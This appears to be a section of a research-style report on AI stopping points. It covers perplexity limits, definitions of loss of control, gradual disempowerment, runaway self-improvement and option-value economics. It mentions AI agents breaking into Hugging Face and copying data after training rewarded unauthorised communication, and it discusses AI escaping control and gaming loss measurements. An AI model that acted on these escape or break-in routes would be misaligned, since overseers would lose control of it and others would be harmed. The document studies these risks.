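The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text one token at a time. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

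Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely options each time. A model that gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the formula takes a geometric average. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39. Lower is better on both scales, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

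OpenAI measures the loss on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the results for models since GPT-3.5:

| Point on the scale | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

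The table's narrow range can cover an important difference in capability, because predicting the last few difficult tokens in a program can require understanding what the program is for. If OpenAI averages per token and uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37 percent, and a model at the bottom of the table would give it about 50 percent.

### Why it appeals as a yardstick

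Perplexity would partly solve the problem that developers know a model's abilities only from occasional tests. A developer can calculate it on the same text as often as it likes during pretraining, without spending five months building a simulated company network, and it tends to fall smoothly. These properties make it the best candidate so far for an AI equivalent of an airspeed indicator. Even Kaplan, who criticises it as the basis for a limit, says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

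A limit on loss also improves on the older idea of limiting computing power, because it would count any improvement in pretraining, whatever its source. A limit on chips would miss the gains developers keep making with the same number of chips.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published loss figures and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Developers who had agreed on two limits that far apart, expecting years to prepare for the second, would have had less than five months to do so.

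Some of the acceleration could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that OpenAI did not correct for changes in how its models divide text into tokens, and notes that the company has little code to test on. He doubts this explains the whole change.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed the publication and released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explained why he would not base a limit on loss alone.

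His main objection is that loss misses what a model learns after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss of the pretrained model underneath. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines hundreds of tests. (Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index, but the scores on the two are not comparable.)

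| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's models, which improved enormously in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss hardly changed.

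Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. A company near a limit on loss would want to make its model look less capable than it is, which is usually easier than making it look more capable. For example, if a model gives a word a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16 when the word is one token, but 4 when the word is split into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, even though the word's overall probability is still 1/16. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would prevent this manipulation, but not the others.

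For the same reason, the companies' numbers can't be compared directly. Each company measures the loss on its own private code, so an outsider can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but can't tell which company is ahead. A shared limit would require every company to measure its loss on the same text, and somebody would have to keep that text secret so that it stayed out of every company's training data.

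The third objection is that developers who could not lower the loss any further would put their effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support, because training had sometimes rewarded the agents involved for communicating without permission. Nobody has tested whether models with the same overall ability are more dangerous when more of that ability comes from reinforcement learning.

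Kaplan would rather track several things together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that he wants outside evaluators working inside the companies. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, because by Kaplan's summary Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and so had already conceded part of the first objection. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki repeated that developers "must establish a stopping point", but this does not answer the point about reinforcement learning.

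### A speed without a runway

Like V1, the proposed limits would be set before they are needed. A company's staff are badly placed to decide how much capability is too much once they have a powerful model, a launch date and a rival about to release something similar. If a numerical limit had been agreed a year earlier, they would at least have to explain any decision to ignore it.

V1, however, is calculated from certified performance, a measured runway and the regulator's definition of safety. Nobody can yet do such a calculation for a loss of 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said after seeing OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer could therefore measure its model's loss accurately and still not know what loss is dangerous.

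The proposal also doesn't connect its limits to how long a stop takes. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can now halt a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. That time doesn't include the slower steps of noticing a problem and deciding to act.

The limits would move, which is not a fault in itself. V1 changes with every takeoff, and regulators have rewritten the rules behind it several times. But a crew can't raise V1 just because it is running late, and the FAA had to answer objections before it changed the stopping rules in 1998. AI companies revise their own frameworks, and the clause on rivals' safeguards gives OpenAI a reason to relax its rules. Aviation has no equivalent, because one airline's late abort does not raise another's V1.

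Outside checking has begun on a small scale. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They could report that OpenAI had crossed an agreed limit, but enforcing that limit would require somebody with the power to refuse OpenAI permission to continue, as the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft.

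### Why a rough limit might be worth having

Supporters of perplexity mostly admit its faults. Mowshowitz says it misses at least half the picture but still calls it highly useful. He wants every leading developer to publish its perplexity figures, even if at first they can only be used to compare a company's models with its earlier ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, calls perplexity a natural measure to set limits around.

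Their case is strongest when compared with the current arrangement, in which each company decides for itself, under commercial pressure, what its thresholds require. A rough limit can also be cautious, like the FAA's assumption of worn brakes on every takeoff. Developers who don't know which loss is dangerous could set the limit early and raise the permitted level of ability once they had better evidence. This would delay useful systems, which could be a serious drawback in a year when AI is solving famous problems in mathematics.

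The faster models improve without better pretraining, the less a limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this rate of improvement from open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a freeze on perplexity, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies facing a cap would try much harder to improve models in other ways.

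An extra eleven months would be valuable if developers used them to learn how to monitor their models, but could do more harm than good if they spent the time on the kind of training that Kaplan fears while everyone was reassured by a steady loss. That is a good reason to pair the limit on loss with a limit on ability after all training, based on the highest score that testers can get from the model. The second limit would bring back the gaps and uncertain results of capability tests, but a company would find it harder to evade both limits.

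## The automation of AI research and the loss of human control

A limit on loss or on ability works only while people can enforce it. The largest point of no return proposed for AI is the moment after which people can no longer enforce such limits, because AI systems have taken over the work of improving AI and people cannot correct or stop the result. OpenAI's framework rates full automation of AI research as Critical, but a company could still switch off a system capable of it, so losing control is a further step. Those who have tried to define loss of control disagree about what people would lose and whether they would lose it at any particular moment.

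### AI that humanity could not stop

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives the strictest definition. It calls AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as people have so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone on Earth agreed to. Being able only to redirect the change does not count as being able to stop it.

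Such a system could consist of many programs that don't cooperate, and it would not need to be generally more intelligent than people. Critch and Krueger list three abilities that might each be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself and using up resources faster than people can react, and persuading nations to hand over control. They compare the second to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal by getting past its immune system.

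AI that becomes prepotent while in use also counts, because people lose control from then on either way. This matters for automated research, where a model used inside a company might help build its successor. Such research also raises a question that Critch and Krueger leave open: if one system builds another that makes the Earth uninhabitable, did the first bring that about?

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI would probably kill people, though it wouldn't have to. People need a narrow range of temperatures, air, water and food that machines don't need. An arbitrary change to the environment on the scale such AI could cause would probably push conditions outside that range, just as an arbitrary planet would probably be uninhabitable. The argument is weakest in assuming that the change would be arbitrary, since developers choose which systems to build and discard many that behave badly.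 Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much care developers take, and they don't estimate them.

A developer also can't test for prepotence directly, because that would mean deploying the system and seeing whether humanity could stop it. The condition about unanimous agreement is also very strict. If humanity could stop a system by uniting but stays divided and never stops it, the system isn't prepotent, though the outcome is the same.

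### Losing influence before losing control

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, put the important date earlier. He argued in 2020 that it is the day on which people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which could come years before any AI holds power. He gave three examples:

- A dangerous AI is still locked inside one company's computers, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals are about to release their own.
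- Fairly weak AI systems are earning so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible.
- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take a warning seriously.

The argument assumes that lost influence can't be regained, which is doubtful in the second and third examples. Political opposition can collapse after a bad enough accident. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to have increased the influence of people who want to slow down, at least for a few months.

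A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of stopping. Suppose you drop a one-kilogram ball and want to catch it in a net. If the net can absorb 20 kg·m/s of momentum, you have about two seconds before the ball is moving too fast to catch, and if it can absorb twice as much, you have about four.

V1 has the same property, since better brakes let a pilot safely abort a takeoff at a higher speed. V1 is still useful because manufacturers have tested the brakes, whereas nobody has tested how much a treaty, a law or a public campaign could slow AI development. The commenter also doubted that something as complex as influence could be reduced to one date. Kokotajlo replied that he meant the loss of whatever influence people still have today, and acknowledged that this loss might happen over several years.

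After the Ypsilanti accident, investigators could calculate the last point at which the captain could have stopped. Historians would have to agree on what would have happened if people had acted differently before they could identify the last point at which people could have kept their influence over AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control with no deciding event. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Even cruel regimes have needed human workers and soldiers, and tended to collapse if they couldn't meet people's basic needs.

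AI could remove that dependence. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to competitors that let AI decide. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI the better choice sooner. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying against the laws meant to restrain them, so a loss of human influence in the economy would spread to politics.

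In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide much, while in the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of control "effectively irreversible". In their account, it can happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot by AI systems.

The account requires that AI replace nearly all human work instead of assisting with it, that governments fail to preserve people's authority as well as their incomes, and that opposition weaken before it wins. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the last assumption. He points out that every feedback loop in the account makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

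Kulveit and colleagues did consider opposition, but they argue that people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because the same economic pressure would be reshaping the state and the culture they would need to organise through. The dispute is therefore about whether the harm becomes obvious while voters and workers still have the power to do something about it.

Jedlička argues that expectation of a technological threshold alone could cause upheaval before anyone reaches it, just as a rumour can make a sound bank fail. That upheaval might halt the slide toward losing human control or lead to something worse, and he doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is.

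### A reversibility threshold for institutions

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds to the gradual account a "reversibility threshold", past which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human expertise through their normal processes. In the paper's mechanism, crises first draw attention away from prevention. To keep up, officials hand more decisions to AI, and the people who could have checked those decisions leave or fall out of practice. Rebuilding their skills would then mean paying to train people for work that AI already appears to do well.

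Let C be an institution's capacity to question what the AI recommends, and D the share of decisions it has handed over. From one year to the next:

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09u)

Here u is 1 if the capacity went unused that year and 0 if people used it. If everything is delegated and nobody practises, capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year. In Sahoo's simulations, an institution reaches the threshold after about 18 years. Formal channels for challenging AI decisions extend this to 25 years, and protected budgets for expert bodies extend it to 38.

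These figures deserve little weight. The part in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity in this equation can fall or stay level but can't recover, whatever anyone does. Sahoo therefore builds in the irreversibility that the paper sets out to explain. The recovery that Sahoo reports under a full package of reforms must come from something else. The number of years also depends on the chosen threshold. At 17 percent a year, capacity halves in under four years and falls to a tenth in about twelve, but nothing in the equation changes at either point. One of the works Sahoo cites for how fast unused skills fade is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which, judging by its title, is about short-term memory and found no decay over time.

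The paper's suggested measures are more useful. They include how often people overrule the AI and how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention. Even these need careful interpretation, since officials might overrule an AI less often because it has improved.

The four definitions describe different losses:

| | What people lose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | The power to stop a global change, even if everyone agrees | When the system is deployed, or grows strong enough in use |
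| Kokotajlo | Most of their remaining influence over the outcome | Possibly years before any takeover |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Command of resources and institutions | Gradually, with no particular date |
| Sahoo | The ability to rebuild expertise by normal means | Past a threshold that nobody has located |

### How much of AI research is automated

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and competes with experts in some kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

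Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With only 92 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so the model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, they scored near or below chance.

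The difference makes sense because an agent reducing a measurable fault can try something, check the score and try again, whereas the value of a research proposal may not be clear for years.

Writing a large share of the code also doesn't mean making a large share of the progress. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the researcher would get only twice as much done. If AI did 90 percent of all the work ten times as fast, research would go about five times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take up more than half of the time. Experiments that need days on thousands of chips could be part of that tenth.

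Cotra and Denain found that since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast as before. Automated research could produce this acceleration, but so could more computing power or better data, and we can't tell from the loss curve which of them did.

### When improvement would run away

Complete automation would not be enough to make improvement run away. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling its ability doubles the amount of research done each month. Suppose also that each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas are used up first. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year:

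| k | Second doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 | 15 months | 33 years |

If k is below 2, progress accelerates until something else holds it back, such as the supply of chips or electricity. If k is above 2, progress slows down even though no human is involved. Nobody has a reliable figure for k, and it could change over time. "Ability" also has no agreed unit. The evidence on automation shows that AI does more of the research than it used to, but gives almost no indication of which row of the table is closest to the truth.

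The scenario in the top row would make it very hard to rely on testing. By the eighth doubling, a doubling takes about seven weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest network, which would be enough time for five doublings.

Runaway improvement and loss of control can also occur separately. A system could improve very fast and still stop when told to, and one that wasn't improving could copy itself somewhere its developer can't reach.

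### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,100 signatures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported more than 1,300 and described the letter as targeting automated AI development in particular.

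Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI. In the thread announcing his resignation, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By his account, many at OpenAI haven't grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic have but believe they must develop the technology first because nobody else will act responsibly. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face has made an agreement between American companies more likely, and that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models.

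Two senior colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

This is good evidence of what people in the companies believe, but weaker evidence that they are right, because neither the thread nor Hubinger's figure rests on a published calculation. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but expected the race to force it to cut corners. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the post, which had by then drawn over 150 million views, left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

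In October, Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, called for an immediate pause in AI development in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). He puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and expects the outcome to be decided within the next two to ten years. The figure is rough and reflects basic disputes that he thinks researchers won't settle until it is too late to change course.

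This is the Collingridge dilemma, but with much worse consequences for acting late. Irving is right that waiting for certainty is itself a decision. But a number that stands for unresolved disputes is little help in deciding how long a pause should last or how much it would be worth giving up for one. Some of the disputes may also be easier to settle than he suggests. For example, companies could measure and publish how much faster their research goes with AI.

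On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI may soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposes an international agreement that people must always keep control. Burnham's tipping point comes earlier than Critch and Krueger's, because people could still shut down AI that was improving itself without direction. That makes it a better place for a limit, provided that someone can tell when a company reaches it. This could be hard to tell, because human direction could shrink gradually until a manager is only approving plans that nobody has read.

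### Slow adoption, correction and the cost of waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators hardly raised measured productivity, partly because factories had to redesign their layouts to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to learn how to control it as they go.

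If they are right, the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear would take a long time and give voters many chances to intervene. The argument is less reassuring about automated research, because an AI company can use a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for a hospital to reorganize or a court to approve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

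Forecasts of automated research have also moved later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and then destroys humanity. He later said that AI would take longer than he had predicted to program by itself, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Models have beaten several trends since then, so his later forecast may also need revising.

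Those who expect humans to keep correcting AI systems can point to the events of 2026, when a government department had a model withdrawn within hours, OpenAI paused its largest training run, and California sued. In every case people acted after something had gone wrong, and they could act because the systems were still easy to switch off. These cases are evidence that people will use their control over AI while they have it, but they don't show that people will keep that control.

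Delay also does harm. Critch and Krueger themselves hope that AI will automate medical research and reduce poverty, and they note that safe, powerful AI could help prevent other catastrophes. Each year that a cure is delayed, people die whom it would have saved, and economists have tried to weigh such losses against the risk. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also say stronger models may be needed to work out how to make later ones safe. Pachocki agrees, but he also calls a race towards self-improving AI risky and favours binding rules to slow it.

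The agents that reduced those ten faults at Anthropic give the executives' argument some support. But the agents used existing models, which would still have been available during a pause on training stronger ones.

### A runway of unknown length

A pilot knows that the runway ends, where it ends, and that the pavement changes abruptly to grass. People dispute whether loss of control has a comparable edge, when it would come, and how abrupt it would be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such edge. Among those who do, Irving expects the next two to ten years to be decisive, Sahoo's simulation takes 18 years to reach it, and Kokotajlo thought that the loss might already have begun. Critch and Krueger's definition implies a sharp limit, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account recovery just becomes harder with each step.

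In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra proposes "self-sufficient" AI as a milestone. Such AI would run its own mines, chip factories, robots and power plants, and could keep expanding if every human died. Until then, AI that got rid of people would soon break down for lack of power and parts, which gives people some leverage. Outsiders could watch for fully automated factories more easily than for a change inside a model. But waiting until this milestone to stop would be dangerously late, because people could lose the will or the political power to switch AI off long before it could manage without them.

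These accounts also lack the other half of V1, a point from which continuing is known to be safe, and Hubinger's statement suggests that Anthropic doesn't have one either. An airline in that position would keep the aircraft at the gate, where it is safe. People who stress the harm of delay reply that humanity is not safe while it waits, because disease and other dangers continue and a less careful developer may go ahead first.

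Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start a superintelligent reinforcement learning run "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". A company at least knows when it starts a training run. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, four days before it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

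## Whether an equivalent of V1 can be calculated for AI

Before starting a training run, a developer could decide the level of capability at which the run must stop. To calculate that level the way a manufacturer calculates V1, the developer would start from the point where harm becomes irreversible and work backwards, allowing for everything that happens between an alarming test and a completed stop.

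### The latest safe trigger

Let L be the level of capability, on some scale that tests can measure, at which harm becomes irreversible. A developer that waits until its model scores L will act too late, for three reasons.

Suppose the model scores just under the agreed trigger today. Nobody will learn that it has passed the trigger until the next test, after a gap D. If capability grows at a rate g, the model gains gD in the meantime. People then have to confirm the result, decide what to do and carry out the stop. If that takes a time T, the model gains another gT. Finally, the test may have put the model below its true level. If s is the usual size of the measurement error and k is the number of such errors that the developer wants to guard against, it should allow a further ks. Subtracting all this from L gives:

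Latest safe trigger = L − g(D + T) − ks

The term gT corresponds to the distance an aircraft covers while stopping, and ks corresponds to cautious assumptions such as worn brakes. The V1 calculation needs no equivalent of gD, because the crew can read the aircraft's speed at any moment.

Suppose that capability grows by 14 index points a year, the recent rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the developer tests every three months and needs two months to stop. Let k be 2 and the error be 2 points, which is realistic because Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) implies a standard error of about that size. Capability would grow by about 5.8 points in those five months, and the allowance for error is 4 points, so the trigger must be about 9.8 points below L, or a little over eight months of progress. Allowing for an unexpected jump of five points as well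 would increase the margin to about 14.8 points, or more than a year of progress.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that L were 165. With the larger margin, the developer would have to begin stopping at about 150, which GPT-5 scored in August 2025. The trend in the best scores did not reach 165 until a year later.

Testing monthly instead of every three months would cut the smaller margin from 9.8 points to 7.5. Even continuous testing would leave a margin of 6.3 points, because stopping would still take time and scores would still contain errors. Setting k at 2 covers random errors about 98 percent of the time, but it does not cover abilities that the testers failed to bring out.

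### What is missing from the calculation

The main difficulty is that nobody knows L. Any error in L shifts the trigger by the same amount, so if experts' estimates of L differ by 20 points, measuring the other quantities more precisely will hardly help.

No general index measures irreversibility, either. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A limit of 165 on the overall index would have stopped GPT-6 Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, which scores higher on software engineering. High scores also don't guarantee practical competence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of the index on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and neither met the standard expected of an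 employee.

Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores can shift by a few points, as Globaia explains. Lee's score of 164 for Fable 5.1 had become 166 by October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anyone who wrote a limit into a contract or law as a number on this index would have to restate it after each recalculation.

Even a perfect index would not define L, because whether a deployment can be reversed depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do. L is lower for a model whose weights are public than for the same model on its developer's servers, and L rises for a model used for hacking when software is better defended. Each way of using a model therefore has its own L, which changes over time.

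The formula also leaves out the other half of V1, the earliest point at which it is safe to continue. On a runway, gaining speed makes stopping harder but also gives the wings the lift they need to continue. Greater AI capability increases the harm a failure could do without itself providing evidence that safeguards work. The closest equivalent to lift would be the help stronger models could give researchers in making later ones safe, but nobody has shown at what level of capability that help would outweigh the added danger.

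### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied irreversible decisions without needing to know exactly where a limit lies. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of natural land. Because development can't be undone, preserving the land keeps open the choice to develop it later, perhaps with better knowledge of what it is worth. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out the value of that better-informed choice, which economists call quasi-option value. Claude Henry made much the same argument, also in 1974. The OECD explains that quasi-option value arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

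*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) develops a similar theory for companies. An opportunity to build a factory is like a financial option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the company should count the lost option as a cost.

Suppose that an AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. Otherwise it brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods. A developer can deploy it now or spend the first period finding out whether it is dangerous:

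| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | +3 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 | +9 |
| Deploy now, with an early withdrawal that limits the loss to 15 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 15 | +16.5 |

Deploying now has a positive expected value, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting has three times the expected value because it avoids the loss altogether, although it gives up a period of gains. Deploying now is better still if the system can be withdrawn. The withdrawal need not be very effective, since deploying now is better than waiting as long as withdrawal keeps the loss below 90.

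That changes when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss were 10,000, and withdrawal limited it to 15 in 99 cases out of 100, deploying now would be worth 6.5, less than the 9 from waiting. A withdrawal plan good enough for a chatbot that flatters its users may be far too unreliable for a system that could help start a pandemic.

The values in the second row depend on what the developer learns while waiting. If it learned nothing, it would face the same gamble with only one period left to profit from deployment. The expected value of deploying would then be −6, so the developer would never deploy, and waiting would have a value of zero. Suppose instead that its research would detect a dangerous system with probability q and never flag a safe one. Waiting would then be better than deploying now only if q were above 60 percent.

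Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, makes the same point about learning and argues that the environmental and financial theories measure the same quantity. They do if someone who expects to learn nothing would still wait, but here they differ. Learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, while the freedom to postpone adds only 6 because deploying now is already worth 3.

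The case for waiting is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. When people can choose how much to commit, irreversibility can favour committing less at first, but it doesn't always. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours a smaller initial commitment more often than economists had recognised, and gives conditions under which it does not.

### Slow adoption of a fast-growing technology

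Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that have already switched can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's abilities. People become more confident that there will be no disaster as time passes without one.

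Under these assumptions, industries should switch gradually, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the paper's main example, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

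A better technology can spread more slowly in the model because faster growth makes an eventual disaster worse and the loss from a short delay smaller compared with the benefits still to come. The 60-year figure is fragile because 3.8 percent is just under the 4 percent a year at which the model discounts the future, so losses in the distant future count almost as much as losses today. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to switch sooner.

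Companies in the model switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order, if the industries that could do the most harm to others have the least to lose. A separate tax for each industry would correct this, but a government would need a lot of information to set it. A simpler rule would bar the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk looked low enough.

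### When people learn only by using it

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their equations for the slower-growing technology, no industry switches to it for the first 18 years, but people's estimate of the chance of a disaster still falls from 20 to 9 percent in that time. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, though it might also add risk.

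Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms are discovered only through use, and sooner if more people use the system. Suppose a system brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 30 percent chance of also doing damage of 30 per period. The chance of discovering the damage in the first period equals the share of people who use the system.

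If the developer can withdraw the system, the best plan is to release it to everyone at once. The first period is worth 1 on average. The second is worth 7, because the developer withdraws the system if it has proved harmful. If nobody can stop using the system, the best plan is to release it to about 58 percent of people first. That plan is worth 3, compared with 2 for releasing it to everyone and 1 for holding it back for one period. These figures leave out discounting and come from Gans's payoff equations, because the draft's printed solutions contain algebraic errors. So when learning requires use, a partial release can be justified even if the harm is irreversible.

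Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps someone make a weapon, and learning this from a first real case would be much worse, but they can't test whether doctors will lose their skills over several years. The argument for learning by use also requires that society can survive the first harm well enough to act on it.

Waiting can be irreversible too. A developer that waits gives up benefits it can't recover later, and it may lose control of the decision to a rival. In the example with the loss of 150, if the chance that a rival releases the dangerous system anyway exceeds 40 percent, waiting is no better for the world than deploying now. This is the best argument for agreements between developers, because an agreement that lowers that chance makes waiting worthwhile again for each of them.

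### The cases side by side

| Case | Is there a discrete moment? | Is it visible? | How long does stopping take? | Is continuing shown to be safe? | Who can stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner at V1 | Yes | Yes, on the airspeed indicator | Under half a minute | Yes, after losing one engine | The captain |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Yes, the first full download | Roughly, since Moonshot chose when to upload | Impossible afterwards | No | Moonshot, before the upload |
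| Claude Fable 5 | None for access, which can end at any time | Not applicable | 4 hours 38 minutes from the order | Disputed | Anthropic or the US government |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, when agents copied the data | Not to OpenAI, for eight days | Shutdown began 5½ hours after the alert | No | OpenAI, or Hugging Face on its own servers |
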